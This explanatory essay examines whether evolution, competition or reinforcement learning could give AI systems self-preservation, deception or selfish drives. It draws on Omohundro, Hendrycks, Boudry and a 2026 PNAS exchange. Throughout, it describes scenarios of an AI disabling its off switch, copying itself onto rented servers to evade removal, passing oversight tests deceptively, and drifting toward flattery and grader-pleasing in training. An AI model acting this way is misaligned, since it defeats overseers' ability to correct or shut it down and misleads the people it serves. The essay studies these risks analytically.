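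A chess-playing robot can decide whether to disable its off switch by comparing expected wins, and the comparison doesn't depend on how it came to want to play chess. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games this year if it keeps running, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off today. If it does nothing, it can expect 80 wins. If disabling the switch takes time in which it would have won five games, it can expect 95, so it disables the switch. If the chance of being switched off were only 2 per cent, it could expect 98 wins by doing nothing, so it would leave the switch alone.

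Bostrom develops the same idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate ones. He adds that software able to copy itself may have little reason to protect any one machine and more reason to protect its goals. He also dislikes the word "drive" here, because most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do so. An agent works out this kind of self-protection for itself as a means to its goals, rather than inheriting it as a habit or a reward.

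So even if the argument from evolved agents is sound about final goals, capable agents might still converge on protecting themselves. Omohundro describes evolution as a weaker force than foresight. He says evolution removes only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own design can consider weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

The experiments neither test nor refute Omohundro's argument. It applies to systems that can model the future effects of their actions, and nobody has shown that the evolved robots or game-playing networks do this. The Q\*bert network is not a counterexample, because its character came back after every jump and kept scoring. An agent that reasoned as Omohundro describes, and wanted only points, would have jumped too. The robots that returned to their nest to recharge don't confirm his argument either, since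 selection had directly favoured robots that did not run out of power.

A proper test would need an agent that can plan, from a lineage in which being switched off never affected the score. The experimenter would teach the agent that a signal its ancestors had never encountered means a shutdown is coming. In half the trials, the shutdown would come before the agent could finish its task, and in the other half, just after it finished. If Omohundro's argument is right, the agent should resist mainly when the shutdown would interrupt the task. An agent with an inherited aversion to shutdown should resist in both cases.

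## Breeding or open competition: what the results imply for AI systems

Omohundro argued that a capable AI system might protect itself because it foresees that a shutdown would interrupt its task. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a different reason to expect self-protection, arguing that competition between AI systems amounts to natural selection. His critics reply that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs. The dispute reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2026. Much of it concerns who controls copying and what the selectors can detect, and the experiments with robots, hens and self-copying programs are relevant to both questions.

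### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He expects AI development to meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and individual users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier versions, imitate rivals and reuse designs and training data. Some agents will also spread more than others, because people will adopt the more accurate or efficient ones and keep those that are hard to switch off.

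Hendrycks gives examples of how selection could favour bad behaviour. An agent with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught", so the less scrupulous agent will generally perform better and spread. People can also switch off a self-contained agent more easily than one that runs their daily operations, so more of the agents that people depend on will stay in use. Competition also limits people's choice of agents, since a company that rejects a profitable but unsafe agent may lose to one that accepts it. He therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection.

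Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often counts. This broad definition makes his claim about selection easier to defend, because selection favours whatever spreads, but it makes the claim less informative about drives. In mEDEA, genomes spread by making robots roam, and the robots had no tendency to protect themselves or dominate others. Hendrycks notes in an appendix that selfishness in his sense need not involve self-preservation or power-seeking, since an agent may spread its information better by giving up resources or sacrificing itself for similar agents.

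He also doubts that the mechanisms behind animal altruism would protect people. AI systems have far more in common with each other than with humans, so kin selection should make them favour each other. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that kin selection requires a cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness, when the ratio must be smaller. His conclusion still holds, because the ratio cannot be smaller than a relatedness near zero. The food-sharing experiment supports this conclusion, since unrelated robots shared almost nothing even when they would have lost only a hundredth of what others gained. But unrelated robots did signal honestly when the experimenters selected whole colonies. Whoever decides what to copy can therefore make up for a lack of kinship, at least while that person stays in charge.

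### Domestication as the alternative

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took nearly the opposite view in 2019. As Boudry and Friederich summarise their argument, humans want to dominate because natural selection shaped them, and AI has no such history, so there is no reason to expect the same drive in it. But machines can evolve, and some, like the robot that evolved to return to its charger, then behave in ways that keep them running. Zador and LeCun's argument therefore applies only to AI developed without evolution, and it doesn't address Omohundro's point that planning alone could lead to self-protection.

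Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection will occur, but his alarming conclusions hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, partly because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

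They also argue that natural selection acts less strongly on AI systems because these systems don't inherit their features from a few parents, as animals do. AI companies borrow from rivals and sometimes redesign a product from scratch. But borrowing is only weak reassurance about any single trait, because bacteria also pass genes between lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads quickly that way.

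In this argument, domestication means that humans control reproduction. It does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI weapons for lethality. Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money or computing time, they would have "gone feral", and selection could then produce systems that seek dominance and resist shutdown. They add that even then, very capable systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

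In 2025, the engineer Eric Drexler wrote that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive (quoted in Boudry's *What Does AI Want?*). If a developer tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that produces the best model, the other nine models disappear, but none could have lasted longer by resisting deletion. Drexler adds that one AI product may call up dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting individual that could have an interest in surviving.

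This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary AI development favours self-preservation, but it doesn't rule out evolved drives in general. The program that bred the charging robots also selected parameters, the connection strengths in their genomes, and the robots still evolved to return to the nest because a flat battery lowered their scores. Such a drive depends on whether staying in operation affects the score, and for most AI systems in training it probably does so only within a task.

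### Breeders, ecosystems and the 2026 exchange

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a PNAS paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

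The abstract draws on digital evolution to claim that, in ecosystems, selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Tierra's parasites and cheaters support the claim about exploitation, but "reliably" goes further than the evidence. The parasites depended on Ray's rule that programs could run each other's code. In the experiments by Cicala and colleagues, programs that behaved differently during tests remained a minority.

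The paper also warns that breeding may not stay safe. Farmers have selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect their ability to control the animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may erode their control.

Boudry replied with a commentary in PNAS that July. In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he accepts the distinction between the scenarios and supports safety measures against self-copying AI, but denies that current methods are bringing the ecosystem scenario close. The PNAS paper he was answering described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward that scenario. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring.

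Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, and gives opposition to nuclear energy as an example. The experiments can help test the factual premises on which the two sides disagree, but they cannot determine how cautious to be.

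### Who controls copying?

The PNAS paper's two scenarios leave out an intermediate case, in which programs copy themselves but a human removes some of them.

| Control over copying | Example | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters' program makes every copy | Robots with blue lights | Honest or misleading light, depending on the breeding scheme |
| Programs copy themselves, and an experimenter removes some | Ofria's Avida populations | Two ways of passing the removal test |
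| Programs copy themselves under fixed rules | Tierra | Parasites, resistance and cheaters |

The intermediate case may be the most relevant to AI, because a company or regulator could end up searching for copies it never authorised. Ofria could delete any organism, yet organisms that "played dead" in his test kept spreading until he measured copying in the population itself. This suggests that being able to delete organisms gives much less control than being able to decide which ones reproduce. The evidence is a single anecdote, but no other experiment in the table is as close to the situation that worries Müller and colleagues.

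Complete control over copying did not ensure good behaviour either. Sims decided which creatures reproduced, and they fell over instead of walking. His design did rule out any advantage from self-copying, because the creatures had no means of copying themselves.

People can no longer be sure that AI systems will reproduce only when people decide they should. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

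Copying alone is not enough for natural selection, because exact copies provide no variation to select. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking the whole deployment for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something produces variants, such as an agent that rewrites its own instructions.
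- Some variants do better than others, for instance in the market or at evading removal.
- The system has access to an environment such as the web, rented computers or robots.

Suppose an agent copies itself to rented servers, earns money there to pay for more copies, and passes on a file of instructions that each copy can edit. A copy that adds "use the cheapest server" can afford two successors where others can afford one. After five generations, it has 32 descendants for every one descended from a copy without that instruction. The lineage evolves even though the underlying model's parameters never change. If the file were locked and nothing else varied, the agent could still fill thousands of servers, but it would not adapt. Rana and Singh therefore want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and tools as well as for models.

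If self-copying AI did escape, both sides expect imperfect removal to select for systems that evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry nevertheless predicts a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Artificial worlds offer little support for this optimism. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, extinctions were frequent when food was plentiful, and O'Donnell and colleagues had to make attacks fail when prey became scarce. Tiny populations like these die out easily, so they are a poor guide to the world's computers, but they do show that evolution doesn't guarantee stable coexistence.

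### Do many breeders amount to blind selection?

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy and modify the model. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the PNAS paper argues that selection by many users, hobbyists and competitors looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement or for evading filters.

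Boudry answers that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, who had purposes even if nobody planned the overall result. He adds that varied tastes should make it harder for one type of AI, such as a selfish one, to take over everywhere.

Boudry is right that selection by many people differs from having no selector. But the poultry experiments show that people can choose a criterion deliberately and still spread a trait that none of them wants. Deaths from pecking rose in a commercial hen line while breeders were selecting it for eggs. The quail experiment provides better evidence about causes, because when a bird in a mixed cage injured its neighbour, it lowered another family's record instead of its own family's.

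By analogy, competition should improve safety when harm falls on the company that caused it. Boudry and Friederich give the example of airlines, which have competed partly on safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. A company whose AI mostly harms people other than its customers is more like the quail in a mixed cage, unless the law makes it pay. The quail experiments show that a breeder's good intentions do not remove this effect, but not how strong it would be in an AI market.

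The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether varied tastes prevent convergence, because each had a single set of rules. Much depends on whether one trait helps under many criteria. Suppose that 50 platforms select for 50 different things, but users everywhere tend to keep a model they have come to depend on. If this gives such models a 10 per cent advantage in each round of copying, they would grow from 1 per cent of the population to 54 per cent in 50 rounds. A trait that helped on half of the platforms and did equal harm on the others would not spread overall. Boudry's argument therefore works only for traits that suit particular tastes.

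### Does deception need a stake in one's own copying?

Boudry writes that deception in biology benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. A moth's misleading wing markings count as deception, even though the moth does not know what it is doing, because the genes behind the markings spread when the markings fool predators. Boudry argues that a deployed language model does not benefit in this way, since its future copying does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, and that it produces only the appearance of deception, just as it can profess love without being in love. Müller and colleagues respond that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whatever its origin, and that this leverage could help the system gain further abilities, including replication.

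The experiment with blue-light robots supports Boudry on one point. Under individual selection, unrelated robots evolved to turn off their lights near the food, while clones signalled honestly. With 20 populations in each group, this is strong evidence that a stake in copying affects which signals evolve in this kind of arena.

But a deceptive behaviour may have benefited only earlier generations. The experimenters never bred from the final generation of robots, so those robots had nothing to gain by hiding food, yet they still turned off their lights near it. A moth on an island without predators would likewise keep its markings. A deployed model's misleading behaviour could therefore be real deception even if, as Boudry argues, the model has nothing to gain from it.

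Training can provide the relevant history of selection for a language model. Hendrycks notes that when people reward an AI for being right, they reward it for saying what they believe is right. If a model sometimes gives a false answer that earns a high reward because its raters believe it, training makes similar answers more common. This is functional deception, although training has spread a way of answering and not an agent with interests of its own. It requires neither a wish to survive nor competition between copies of the model.

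Boudry and Friederich also say it may be circular to claim that AI systems will hide their selfish aims from human selectors, because the claim assumes the systems already have such aims. This is a fair objection to arguments that start by assuming that AI systems scheme. It does not apply to Ofria's organisms, which evolved to pass his test without having any aims.

It is less clear how reassuring Ofria's eventual success should be. Boudry says that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining the model, which makes deception a disadvantage. Hendrycks would answer that this penalises only the deception that companies detect, and he compares it to the Volkswagen cars that ran more cleanly during emissions tests. Both outcomes occurred in Ofria's experiment, where the organisms got past two versions of the test before he defeated them with a better measurement. He noticed the problem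 because copying rates in the main population were easy to read. A company has no equally simple measure of whether its model misleads people outside the test.

### Does greater ability make control harder?

The contrast between cows and AI in the PNAS paper is too simple. Breeders have sometimes selected for controllability directly, as with the many dogs bred for obedience. Selecting hens for a seemingly harmless trait such as egg production can also make them more aggressive. The risk depends on how strongly the trait people select is correlated with the trait that worries them.

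Suppose that developers keep the top fifth of AI variants by ability, and that copies inherit their traits exactly. If ability follows a normal distribution, its average rises by about 1.4 standard deviations. The change in skill at evading control is then

change in evasion = correlation × 1.4

If the correlation is 0.3, evasion rises by 0.42 standard deviations in one generation, even though nobody selected for it. If the correlation is zero, evasion stays the same, and if it is −0.3, evasion falls by 0.42 standard deviations. The PNAS paper assumes the correlation is positive and Boudry doubts it, but no experiment with robots or self-copying programs has measured the correlation for agents of increasing intelligence.

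Decades of selection for skill have not made chess computers harder to control, which Boudry offers as a counterexample. But a standard chess program can only choose moves and cannot affect its operator or its off switch, so it would remain controllable even if greater ability tended to undermine control. An agent that can write code and use the internet would be a better test.

The experiments show that evading control takes no intelligence, since Ofria's organisms were short programs that could not learn. This supports the warning in the PNAS paper that evolving AI could become dangerous before it reaches human-level ability. The experiments don't support the paper's further claim that more ability makes the problem worse, because none of them compared more and less capable agents under the same controls.

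Müller and colleagues add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures easy to miss. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses would miss it about nine times in ten, but every million uses after release would produce ten failures on average. Boudry replies, correctly, that breeders have always judged animals by their outward traits, but long use does not make the method reliable. The high scorer in Q\*bert failed in most games that differed only in how they started, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

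### What reinforcement learning selects

The PNAS exchange is mostly about copying and discarding whole systems, but much of what shapes an AI model happens earlier, in training. In reinforcement learning, the competition is usually between one model's own attempts at a task.

Suppose a model gives flattering answers in 20 per cent of its attempts and frank answers in the rest, and that raters give flattery a reward of 0.9 and frankness 0.6. The average reward is 0.66. In one simple form of reinforcement learning, each behaviour's share changes by

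change = step size × share × (its reward − average reward)

With a step size of 1, flattery gains 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 and rises from 20 to about 25 per cent. Biologists use an equation of the same form, the replicator equation, to describe competing types in a population, so behaviours can spread within a single model much as types spread within a population.

Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution still differ in ways that affect which drives they produce. A model is not deleted when an attempt scores badly, so training favours avoiding deletion only if a shutdown during the task would reduce the reward. Evolution selects whole genomes by their total score, whereas reinforcement learning can often give credit to particular actions. A model also uses the same parameters for every task, so a habit learned in one task can appear in another.

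A language model can also have far more information about its scoring than an evolved robot. Robot C, which drove to the lamp, had no access to its score, so it could not have been trying to raise its score. A language model can form beliefs about what its grader rewards, so training might teach it to act on them.

Højmark and colleagues developed a test for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). If a model seeks reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents in which the grader favours one thing and users or developers want another. Without this conflict, a model taught that the grader favours a certain style of code might adopt the style to seek reward, or because it inferred that users like the style too.

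Researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. As in the devaluation test for animals, the researchers change what the agent believes about an outcome and then observe what it does. The test therefore comes closer to detecting a represented goal than anything the experimenters did with evolved robots.

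The result is also relevant to Boudry's view that apparent motives in language models come from imitating human text. All the versions had the same earlier training on text, so that training cannot by itself explain why the later versions sided more with the grader. The training on text may still have supplied the pattern that reinforcement learning strengthened. The evidence comes from one run of one model, and it concerns pleasing a grader, not wanting to survive or spread.

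Researchers could adapt the test to look for a wish to spread. They might teach some copies of a model that a harmless habit, such as ending answers with a question, leads developers to copy the model more widely, and teach other copies that it leads developers to copy the model less. Both groups would also learn that graders and users don't care about the habit. If the model aimed to spread, the first group should use the habit more. Finding no difference would be evidence against a represented goal of spreading, but it would not refute Hendrycks, who allows for selfish behaviour without intent.

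In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and colleagues model mathematically how such traits spread. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, divided evenly among its tasks. A trick that works in only one task gets 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten tasks, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

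This prediction complicates Boudry's argument that diverse criteria keep AI systems from converging. Dog breeders with different tastes produced different breeds because they bred separate lineages. When developers apply thousands of criteria to a single model, they may strengthen whatever traits help it meet most of them. Researchers could check this by training two copies of one model with equal computing power, one on ten kinds of task and the other on a thousand, and then giving both the contrastive test.
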